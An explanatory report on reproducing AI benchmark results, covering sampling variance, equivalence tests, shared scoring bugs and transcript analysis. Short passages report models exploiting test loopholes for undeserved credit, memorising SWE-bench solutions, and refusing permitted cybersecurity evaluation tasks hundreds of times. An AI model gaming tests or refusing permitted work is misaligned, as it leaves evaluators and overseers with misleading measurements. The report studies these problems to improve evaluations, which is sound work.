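| Source of variation | What the evaluator can do | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Set and log the temperature and, where possible, the seed | Support those settings |
| Rounding and batching | Run several epochs | Use batch-invariant code and the same type of chip |
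| Serving faults | Log errors and read suspicious replies | Fix the fault and say when it occurred |
| Silent updates | Log the model's name and the date | Give each version a permanent name |
| Retirement | Keep the outputs for rescoring | Keep the old version available |

Running more epochs makes the average more reliable but doesn't make any single answer repeatable. Didenko and colleagues found no hosted service that guarantees repeatable answers, and they quote Anthropic's documentation as warning that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". A provider has little reason to slow down its whole service by a third for a few evaluators, but it could run a separate batch-invariant version for them and charge more for it. This would be especially useful for testing agents, because an outsider could replay a long run and see exactly where a change in the scaffold made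 a difference.

Evaluators can do most of this alone with an open-weight model, because they keep the model file and choose the chip, the number format and the template. vLLM, a popular program for running such models, has a setting that turns on batch-invariant computation, and its *Batch Invariance* guide lists supported chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. With this setting on, two institutes using the same type of GPU and the same software could expect identical answers to a set of questions. If their GPUs differed, they would need something like Cooper and colleagues' software, or they could use FP32 and accept a few differences.

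This is harder for the largest models, which have to be split over many GPUs. At its launch in September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode worked with models split over at most two. An evaluator who runs a model privately can also introduce serving faults, just as a commercial provider can. The developer of an open-weight model probably produced the published scores on its own servers, so an outsider would need to know the hardware, number format and batch sizes to have any chance of getting the same answers word for word.

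## How close must two results be to count as the same?

How close two results must be depends on how many items the test has, how many times each side ran it, and how consistently the model answers. Two single runs of an unchanged setup can easily differ by four points on a test of 198 questions, and can differ by more than ten on a suite of 40 agent tasks. Before deciding whether a rerun matched, an outsider has to work out how much random variation to expect and how large a difference would matter.

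### Two sources of variance

Suppose a developer reports 83% on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The score could have been different for two reasons. The test could have contained 198 other questions, some of them easier or harder for this model. The model could also have answered the same questions differently, because of random sampling and rounding.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by writing the score on item i as

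s_i = x_i + e_i

Here x_i is the model's average score on that item over many attempts, and e_i is the luck of one attempt. If the model attempts each of n items K times, the variance of the overall score is

Var(score) = (Var(x) + v/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and v is the average within-item variance. If a model gets an item right with probability p, the variance for that item is p(1 − p). This is zero if the model always gets the same result and 0.25 if it is right half the time. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and a score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of its long-run average about 95% of the time.

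When the outsider uses the same 198 questions as the developer, the choice of questions no longer matters. If the questions happen to suit the model, both scores benefit equally, and the difference between them stays the same. Only the luck of the attempts is left, and each side contributes its own share. If the developer ran the test K₁ times and the outsider K₂ times, then

SE(difference) = √( (v/n) × (1/K₁ + 1/K₂) )

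The same reasoning applies to related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Miller shows that ignoring such groups can make a standard error a third of its correct size. That matters for claims about the model's general ability, but the effect of a shared passage cancels when a rerun is compared with the original, because both use the same questions.

### A worked example

To use the formula, the outsider needs a value for v. This section assumes 0.06 for the 198 questions and 0.10 for a suite of 40 agent tasks, though neither value was measured. The first is roughly the value for a model that always gets the same result on 150 of the questions and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 48. The second is the value for a model that has an even chance of success on each of 16 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 24.

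| Step | 198 questions, 1 run each | 198 questions, 16 runs each | 40 tasks, 1 run each | 40 tasks, 16 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with v | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Divide by the number of runs | 0.06 | 0.00375 | 0.10 | 0.00625 |
| Divide by the number of items | 0.000303 | 0.0000189 | 0.0025 | 0.000156 |
| Double it, since both sides vary | 0.000606 | 0.0000379 | 0.005 | 0.000313 |
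| Take the square root (standard error) | 2.46 points | 0.62 points | 7.07 points | 1.77 points |
| Multiply by 1.96 (95% range) | 4.8 points | 1.2 points | 13.9 points | 3.5 points |

If nothing has changed, two single runs of the question set will differ by no more than about 4.8 points in 95% of cases, and two averages of 16 runs by no more than about 1.2 points. Two single runs of the agent suite can differ by about 14 points, or five to six tasks.

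The last step uses the normal distribution as an approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against doing this for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, so the figures for the agent suite are rough, despite their decimal places.

### Comparing item by item

If both sides' item scores are available, the outsider doesn't need to assume a value for v. A paired comparison, like METR's between its two platforms, uses the difference between the two scores on each item. The standard deviation of those 198 differences, divided by √198, is the standard error of the overall difference.

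For single runs with right-or-wrong scoring, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an even simpler method that considers only the items whose result flipped. If the setup hasn't changed, a flip from right to wrong is as likely as one from wrong to right. With v at 0.06, the outsider should expect about 24 flips among the 198 questions (2 × 0.06 × 198). A 14 to 10 split is no reason for concern, but a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

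The number of flips is informative too. If 48 questions flipped, 24 in each direction, the two scores would be identical, but there would be twice as many flips as expected. The outsider should then suspect a difference in the setup. Some flips are normal, however. When Kübler and colleagues ran exactly the same command twice on 25,282 items, 1.3% of the items flipped, although the score moved by only 0.02 points.

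### How many epochs to run

More epochs reduce v/K but do nothing about Var(x). Miller's rule is therefore to choose K so that

v/K ≪ Var(x)

Beyond that point, further epochs hardly improve the estimate. For right-or-wrong scores averaging 83%, the total variance is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141. Subtracting the 0.06 due to luck leaves 0.081 for Var(x). With one epoch, luck contributes 0.06 compared with 0.081 from Var(x), so it is still a large part of the uncertainty. Ten epochs reduce luck's contribution to 0.006, which is small enough for most purposes. Abbas and colleagues apply the rule to Inspect Evals by running 100 random items for ten epochs and estimating both variances from the results.

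The rule is designed for estimating how well a model would do on similar questions, and it gives too few epochs for checking a rerun. Var(x) cancels when two runs of the same setup are compared, so adding epochs to both keeps reducing the error toward zero, and quadrupling them halves it. In Miller's example of two different models tested on 198 questions, going from one epoch to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but more epochs could never bring it below about 6.6, because different questions are hard for each model.

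The item scores also give a much better estimate of the noise than the run averages do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 coin-toss questions and estimated the variance both ways. The estimate from the five averages was about 500 times more variable than the estimate from the individual questions.

### What is wrong with a fixed 5% tolerance

If Inspect Evals' 5% rule means five percentage points, it is about right for single runs of the 198 questions, because an unchanged setup would fail it about 5% of the time.

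It is much too strict for a single run of the agent suite. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so the rerun fails if the two scores differ by three tasks or more. With v at 0.10, this would happen about 38% of the time even if nothing had changed, and a contributor could then spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

The tolerance is too loose for a large or often repeated test. Suppose a faulty prompt lowers the model's score by three points on the 198 questions, and each side runs the test 16 times. The standard error is 0.62 points, so the fault should be obvious, but the rerun would pass the 5% check almost every time. On their much larger set of questions, Kübler and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B that used less precise numbers for part of its calculations scored 0.79 points lower. Chance would produce a drop that large less than once in 10,000 times, but it would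 have passed even with a 2% tolerance.

A better check would include the number of items and runs and a tolerance derived from them. But an outsider could use that tolerance only to judge whether chance can explain the difference between two results.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't a match

Suppose the developer's agent solves 60% of the 40 tasks and the outsider's solves 50%, with one run each. The 10-point difference isn't statistically significant, because chance can explain a difference of up to 13.9 points. But the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 4 points in the outsider's favour to 24 in the developer's, so the results are compatible with both an unchanged setup and a serious fault.

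In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or noisy to find one. If failing to find a difference counted as reproduction, running fewer test items would make any score easier to reproduce.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The outsider starts from the assumption that the two setups differ by at least some margin m, and has to collect enough evidence to reject it. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), works as follows:

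1. Choose m before seeing the results.
2. Calculate the difference between the scores and its standard error.
3. Calculate the 90% interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.
4. Call the results equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect that would matter. If the developer claims that its model beats a rival's by 83% to 79%, an error of four points would erase the lead, so a margin of two points seems reasonable. Choosing the margin before the run is essential, because afterwards anyone can find one wide enough to fit the result.

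Suppose the rerun of the 198 questions comes out half a point below the developer's score. With one run each, the 90% interval for the gap is 0.5 ± 4.05, or −3.5 to 4.6 points. This goes well outside ±2, so the outsider can't yet call the results equivalent. With 16 runs each and the same gap, the interval is 0.5 ± 1.01, or −0.5 to 1.5 points. This falls within ±2, so the outsider can call the results equivalent.

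For the agent suite, single runs cannot show that two results agree to within even five points. The interval extends 11.6 points on either side of the observed difference, so two identical scores would fail. With 16 runs per result, it extends 2.9 points, and the results pass if the scores are within about two points of each other.

The outsider can calculate in advance how many runs each side needs for an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed:

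K = 2v × (1.645 + 1.28)² / (n × m²)

For the 198 questions and a two-point margin, this gives 0.12 × 8.56 / (198 × 0.0004), or about 13 runs. The agent suite needs about 17 runs for a five-point margin and about 107 for a two-point margin. Few people will pay for 107 runs of an agentic test, so most will have to accept a wider margin or use more tasks.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied the same test to compressed models, which developers often describe as equivalent to the originals. None of the 16 claims that Singh audited stated a margin in advance. Singh estimates that GPQA would typically need 749 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two points if the models are truly equal. That number seems too low, because the interval has to fit inside the margin on both sides and Singh's formula only accounts for one side. With 749 questions,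 the chance would be about 60%, and raising it to 80% would take about 1,040 questions.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the languages for four models. All were 4.8 points or less, well within a ten-point margin, so the results counted as equivalent.

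### When the developer publishes only an average

The outsider cannot make a paired comparison without the developer's item scores, but can estimate v from their own repeated runs, because v should be the same for both sides if the setup is unchanged. The formula for the difference then requires only the number of items and the number of runs behind each score.

The outsider can also roughly estimate v from the score alone. Wang found that a simple model of question difficulty fits many tests well. The model implies a within-item variance of about p(1 − p)/2, where p is the average score. For a score of 83%, that is 0.07, close to the value assumed here. The estimate is less reliable at low temperatures, where answers vary less.

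If the developer doesn't say how many runs it averaged, the safest assumption is one. In that case, even if the outsider reruns the test an unlimited number of times, the developer's single run of the 198 questions still contributes a standard error of 1.74 points, so the 95% range can't fall below 3.4 points.

Epoch AI compared its GPQA Diamond scores with those reported by developers and found no significant differences. Epoch's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points. If it ran each model its usual 16 times, random variation in the answers could contribute at most 0.9 points, even if every answer were a coin toss. In that case, most of the standard error must have come from the choice of questions. Both sides used the same questions, so including that error made Epoch's test less sensitive than it could have been.

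The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. Under Wang's model, v would be about 0.11 at Maverick's score. If Meta reported a single run, chance could explain a difference of up to 4.8 points, so there is nothing to investigate. If Meta averaged 16 runs, chance could explain only 1.6 points, so the two setups probably differed in some way. Developers could settle such questions by publishing the number of runs they averaged.

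None of these calculations helps if the published score was the best of several runs.

### What NIST's mixed models add

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey, et al., 2026), a NIST report numbered AI 800-3, distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of items in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar items the test could have included. A rerun checks benchmark accuracy, so it should leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items. A claim that the model is good at science has to include that uncertainty because it is about generalized accuracy.

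The report recommends that evaluators consider generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields. A simple version for right-or-wrong items is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b_i

Here p is the probability that the model gets item i right, a is the model's ability, and b_i is how easy the item is. The method assumes that the b_i all come from one distribution, usually a bell curve, and so uses data from the other items to improve the estimate of each b_i.

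Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 models and three tests. It gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. It also estimated the difficulty of every question, which can expose faulty ones. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates.

The method also separates variation between items from variation within them. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes two sets of reasoning questions, one on reading small tables and the other on judging whether arguments are valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on both sets but was more consistent on each table question than on each argument, so a rerun of the arguments should vary more. This is a good reason to measure v instead of guessing it from the score.

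In exchange, the evaluator has to make more assumptions. If the item difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, the narrower intervals may be wrong. NIST notes that the method provides some ways to check its assumptions. The method is probably unnecessary for a simple rerun on the same items, since a paired comparison is enough and requires fewer assumptions. It is more useful for corroborating a result with new questions, where the choice of items matters again.

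### What Inspect calculates, and what it leaves to the analyst

Most of Inspect's scorers report accuracy and its standard error by default. If there are several epochs, Inspect averages each item's scores before calculating the standard error across items, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* guide. Miller recommends this. Treating 16 answers to each of 198 questions as 3,168 independent results would make the standard error far too small. A user who turns off the averaging with `--no-epochs-reducer` would make this mistake.

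Inspect can also calculate a confidence interval, with a separate version, `ci_wilson()`, for right-or-wrong scores. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference suggests using the ordinary interval to see whether two models' accuracies overlap. This check works poorly for a rerun because each interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Suppose the developer and the outsider each run the 198 questions 16 times, and the developer gets 83% while the outsider gets 80%. Each default interval extends about four points either way, so the two overlap heavily. But with v at 0.06, the three-point difference is almost five times its standard error, so the setups almost certainly differ.

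The built-in metrics don't include a paired comparison, a split of the variance or an equivalence test. The analyst can add the first and last in a few lines of Python, once the item scores from the two logs are in tables with one row per item and one column per epoch:

```python
import numpy as np

margin = 0.02                      # chosen before the rerun

# one difference per item, after averaging over epochs
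diff = rerun.mean(axis=1) - developer.mean(axis=1)

gap = diff.mean()
se = diff.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(len(diff))
low, high = gap - 1.645 * se, gap + 1.645 * se

equivalent = -margin < low and high < margin
```

The rows must list the same items in the same order. Each item's score must also be an average over epochs, so the code isn't suitable for scores that count an item as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

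Existing tools can do parts of this work. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, compares every pair of models in a set and estimates how many items a comparison needs. Kübler and colleagues' script works with EleutherAI's harness.

An outsider with 16 runs can test the analysis before relying on it by comparing the first eight runs with the last eight, which should show no real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check on two samples from the same model. If the two halves disagree by much more than the formula predicts, the provider may have changed something partway through.

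Estimating v requires at least two epochs, and Inspect runs only one unless the user asks for more. If a developer keeps the default, readers can't tell from the published log how much the model's answers vary. Running a random sample of the items several times would be enough to estimate this and would take little extra compute.

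## Does agreement between two runs of the same code confirm a result?

Two scores can pass an equivalence test and still both be wrong. When a developer and an outsider use the same tasks, scaffold and scorer, any mistake in those parts affects both scores. Agreement is therefore good evidence that the developer reported the run correctly, but weak evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

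### What a rerun can and can't reveal

Each score has three parts:

Developer: S₁ = θ + b + e₁

Outsider: S₂ = θ + b + e₂

Here θ is the score that a faultless version of the test would give, b is the error from the shared tasks and code, and e₁ and e₂ are the random errors in each run. Subtracting one score from the other leaves e₁ − e₂, so b cancels out. Running more epochs reduces the random errors but not b.

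If ten of 100 programming tasks have faulty scoring code that rejects every correct solution, a model that solves 70 tasks, including those ten, scores 60%. The developer publishes 60%, an outsider running the same code also gets 60%, and nobody notices the ten-point error. Someone who wrote separate scoring code would have a better chance of catching it. If two scoring programs each misjudged 10% of the tasks and their mistakes were unrelated, both would misjudge only 1%. The real overlap is probably larger, because an unclear task description can mislead two programmers in the same way.

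A rerun can reveal misreporting, selective runs and other problems that affect only one of the scores. An institute has to check for these problems first, because debating whether a test measures hacking skill is of little use if the published score came from the wrong model. Shared code also gives more people a reason to look for mistakes, and one correction can help everyone who uses it.

### The Terminal-Bench audit

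Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows that two runs of the same code can share large errors. Before its release, people and language models checked its 89 tasks, and testers searched for exploits. Within months of the release, its issue trackers had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit behind version 2.1. AI agents collected evidence about each task and proposed repairs, which the maintainers reviewed. In 16 of the 28 repaired tasks, the instructions did not match the scoring code. For example, one scorer required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. The other faults came from changes in outside material or from the environment, such as tight memory limits.

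The researchers then ran 19 agents (combinations of a model and a scaffold) on the old and repaired versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change on the repaired tasks. At most 15% of attempts at each of these five had passed before the repairs, and more than half passed afterwards. Agents had often solved these tasks before the repairs but been marked as failing. Some other repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version.

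The order of the agents changed much less. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.958. Its formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an agent moves and n is the number of agents. With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, which is what would happen if every agent moved about 1.6 places. No agent moved more than three.

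So the old version was good enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, but not to choose between agents ranked close together on the leaderboard. It was also unsuitable for decisions that depended on the score itself, such as whether an agent had crossed a danger threshold. Rerunning the same code would not have fixed these errors, even if the results matched every time.

In the audit, Claude Code and Codex worked separately and agreed well on which tasks were faulty and why (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But Buchanan and colleagues warn that "agreement measures consistency rather than correctness". Their figures imply that the workflow flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which the maintainers repaired, and that it missed eight others that needed repair. The workflow was useful for deciding which tasks people should check, but it couldn't replace their judgement.

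### When the errors favour some models

Shared errors distort a ranking less if they affect every model about equally. The errors in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, probably affect some models more than others.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. For example, one test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

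OpenAI chose problems that o3 found difficult, so the other 362 probably have fewer faults. Even so, the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole set. If nobody could solve any of them without luck or inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recall details of some problems or their solutions, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't explicitly requested in the description, and the model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly when it was added to the software.

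In the notation above, each model has its own b, which depends partly on its training data. Rerunning every model could therefore reproduce all the published scores and still rank the models in the wrong order. OpenAI claims that improvements on the test no longer reflect meaningful progress in software development. This goes somewhat beyond its evidence, because it didn't measure how many points each model gained from memory, but it has good reason to distrust small differences between models. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

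### One bug, many users

A mistake in a framework can affect many tests at once. According to the copy of Inspect's release notes at Safety CLI, version 0.3.23 fixed a bug in the `match` scorer, which had failed to recognise numbers containing periods. Two institutes that used the earlier code could have marked the same correct answers wrong and taken their agreement as confirmation of the result.

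A more recent bug affected outside agent products connected to Inspect. Before version 0.3.287, released on 31 October 2026, a limit meant for one such agent could end the whole test item, according to the UK AI Security Institute. This could have lowered scores for some scaffolds but not others. In each case, however, a single release fixed the bug for everyone who upgraded.

In an audit of 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 tests, Buchanan and colleagues also found two errors in shared scoring code that affected 13 of the tasks. One scorer ran the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters. With 13 separate scorers, a single error would have affected fewer tasks, but someone might have had to find and fix 13 different errors.

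Abbas and colleagues, who ran Inspect Evals, warned early on that a central collection of evaluations could become a single point of failure, spread errors through the field or create "evaluation monocultures" that miss important abilities. According to Inspect Evals, the UK institute, CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND all use the collection, so the warning applies to many of the organisations that might otherwise check one another's work.

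Checking new ports against the original scores can preserve old mistakes. Abbas and colleagues list buggy reference implementations among the problems they faced. A contributor who copied such a bug would match the published score, while one who fixed it might get a score outside the 5% tolerance and have to explain why. The contributor who fixed it should report scores with and without the bug so readers can see how much it matters.

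The collection's change history also shows the benefit of central maintenance. MLE-Bench tests whether agents can do well in machine learning competitions. One competition, on recognising whales, had become unavailable, so on 19 February 2026 the maintainers released a fix that skips it. A week later they raised the time limit for each item to six minutes. Inspect Evals marked both changes with new version numbers, and users got the changes by upgrading.

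Sharing code seems to help people find bugs that cause crashes or obviously wrong scores, because any user can report them. It helps less with design choices that look normal. For example, the UK AI Security Institute explains that two of Inspect's scorers count an answer as wrong if it doesn't follow the requested format. That is a reasonable default, but every user who keeps it is measuring how well a model follows the format as well as how well it knows the subject.

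### Tuning and loopholes

A developer can exploit such defaults without seeing the test questions, by training a model on the answer format, tool names and message style of a public harness. Suppose a model can answer 85% of the questions correctly but puts 6% of those answers in the wrong format. Fixing only the format would raise its score from about 80% to 85%. An outsider who used the same harness would confirm the improvement, although the model would be no better at the subject.

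Tuning a model to a public test harness isn't necessarily cheating, because following instructions and using tools properly are useful abilities. A model that wastes half its messages on malformed commands is a worse agent. But the tuning is a problem if the gain disappears in any other harness. An evaluator can check by rewording the instructions, renaming the tools and asking for a different answer format. If a model drops from 85% to 75% while its rivals hardly change, its developer may have tuned it to the public version. The model could also be sensitive to wording, so the drop would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove tuning.

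Models can also find loopholes by themselves. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same weaknesses in shared tests to get credit without doing the intended work, although on most of its tests they rarely succeeded. Every copy of the test has the same loophole, so a rerun gives the same undeserved credit.

After a loophole in a test is closed, logs of earlier runs are still needed to work out how it affected old scores. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that users who discovered a loophole in SWE-bench could estimate its effect on existing results because the test's public repository held logs from the leaderboard entries. CAISI also suggests adding scoring checks that the agent can't see. Some of these checks should stay out of the public code, or developers could eventually tune their agents to them as well.

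### Reading the logs

Logs can also reveal faults other than loopholes. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at private cybersecurity tasks in Inspect. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. It submitted most of these refusals through the tool for submitting answers.

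The institute had run every task ten times per model, but repetition couldn't solve this problem because repeated refusals would still have produced a low score. The institute called the problem a "serious fault" because it couldn't judge whether the model could solve tasks the model hadn't attempted.

The logs also showed that recorded settings can be misleading. The institute had set reasoning to "high" for two other models, but they hardly used it. An outsider who matched the settings would probably have reproduced the score without learning this.

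Logs sometimes show a difference in setup that the documentation leaves out. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had run the benchmark without it.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in full, so evaluators increasingly use language models to search them. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure for this. The authors come from the UK institute, CAISI, METR and several other organisations. They advise evaluators to:

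1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the logs in a database.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Build a scanner, a program that searches for those signs.
6. Compare its results with human labels.
7. Use the results.

Their example is an unexpectedly low score on the Inspect Evals version of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. The researchers read transcripts manually and found that the agent sometimes refused important steps or gave up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. The model's category matched the human label in 99.0% of cases.

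That figure is a little less impressive than it looks. The researcher running the analysis supplied the labels, and the team changed the definition of an indirect refusal after seeing the results. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but gives the accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4, even though Dubois and colleagues themselves advise evaluators to validate a scanner again whenever they change its model.

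### Reproducing the analysis

Scanners therefore create a second reproducibility problem. With three possible judge models, three sets of definitions and a choice between labelling single messages or whole transcripts, an analyst already has 18 ways to analyse the same logs. An analyst who tried several and published only the most interesting result could mislead readers even if each choice was defensible.

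The UK institute released Transect, an open-source tool built on Inspect Scout, partly to deal with this. The analyst writes the task's context and the definition of each category into a reusable file, and specifies the judge models separately (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). Transect then places the labels on a timeline beside recorded events such as token use and messages from human operators. A reader can click through from a label to the part of the transcript it describes.

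To make an analysis reproducible, they recommend keeping the transcripts, the rule for selecting runs, the category definitions, the judge's settings, any custom code, the results, and the software and model versions. Others can then re-examine the stored labels without running the judge again, which may produce different labels.

Pilditch and colleagues tested the tool on one long run in which an agent tried to produce a machine learning paper. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels for the type of research activity agreed in 81.7% of cases. Only two outputs received the label "hypothesising". The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or Claude may have missed them in outputs that were mostly about something else, because it had to choose one main activity for each output.

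The researchers caution that stable labels aren't necessarily valid. Five passes by the same model could share a misunderstanding, just as five reruns of the same code could share a faulty scorer. Their example illustrates this especially well because Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and the agent under study. A different judge model would have been a better check, and labels from human experts would have been better still.

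Even a carefully built scanner may miss faults. The UK AISI revised one of its automated monitors several times and checked it against examples that people had found, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. An evaluator who reports that a scanner found no faults should also report how many known faults it missed.

### Checking the report and checking the claim

Rerunning a test in shared code is a sensible way to check the developer's report. To check the broader claim about the model, it makes sense to use an independent test or separate elicitation, with another team's prompts, scaffold and budget.

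In research on several agentic tests, the UK AISI found that evaluations with a fixed compute budget can systematically underestimate what models can do. A rerun with the developer's compute budget would repeat the underestimate. If the developer claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a separate attempt to elicit its capabilities is therefore more important than another matching score.

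Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 60% of 200 capture-the-flag challenges, and an institute can afford 1,000 attempts. It could divide them as follows:

| Attempts | Use | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One rerun of every challenge with the developer's code and settings | Whether the developer reported the score correctly |
| 400 | Two attempts at every challenge with the institute's own prompts and scaffold | Whether the model can do better |
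| 400 | Four attempts at each of 100 new challenges with separate scoring code | Whether the result extends beyond the original test |

If the within-item variance is 0.10, chance could explain a gap of about six points between the rerun and a single run by the developer. The new challenges give a much less precise comparison, because they may be easier or harder for this model. Even if they come from the same range of difficulty, any score from about 50% to 70% would be consistent with the original 60%. Results on them can support the claim that the model is fairly good at such challenges but can't confirm the exact score.

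The institute should do the rerun first, because a match with the reported result would make misreporting an unlikely explanation for a low score on the new challenges.

To keep the new test independent, the people who write it should work from the claim, not the developer's code, and keep the challenges private. OpenAI recommends privately written tests and cites its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the solutions. It acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources, so few organisations could do it for every model and every claim.

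The institute can still use Inspect to run the new test, since writing a new framework would take far more work than writing new challenges. Both tests would then share any bugs in Inspect. The institute could look for these bugs with little work by running 20 of the challenges in a second framework and comparing the transcripts.
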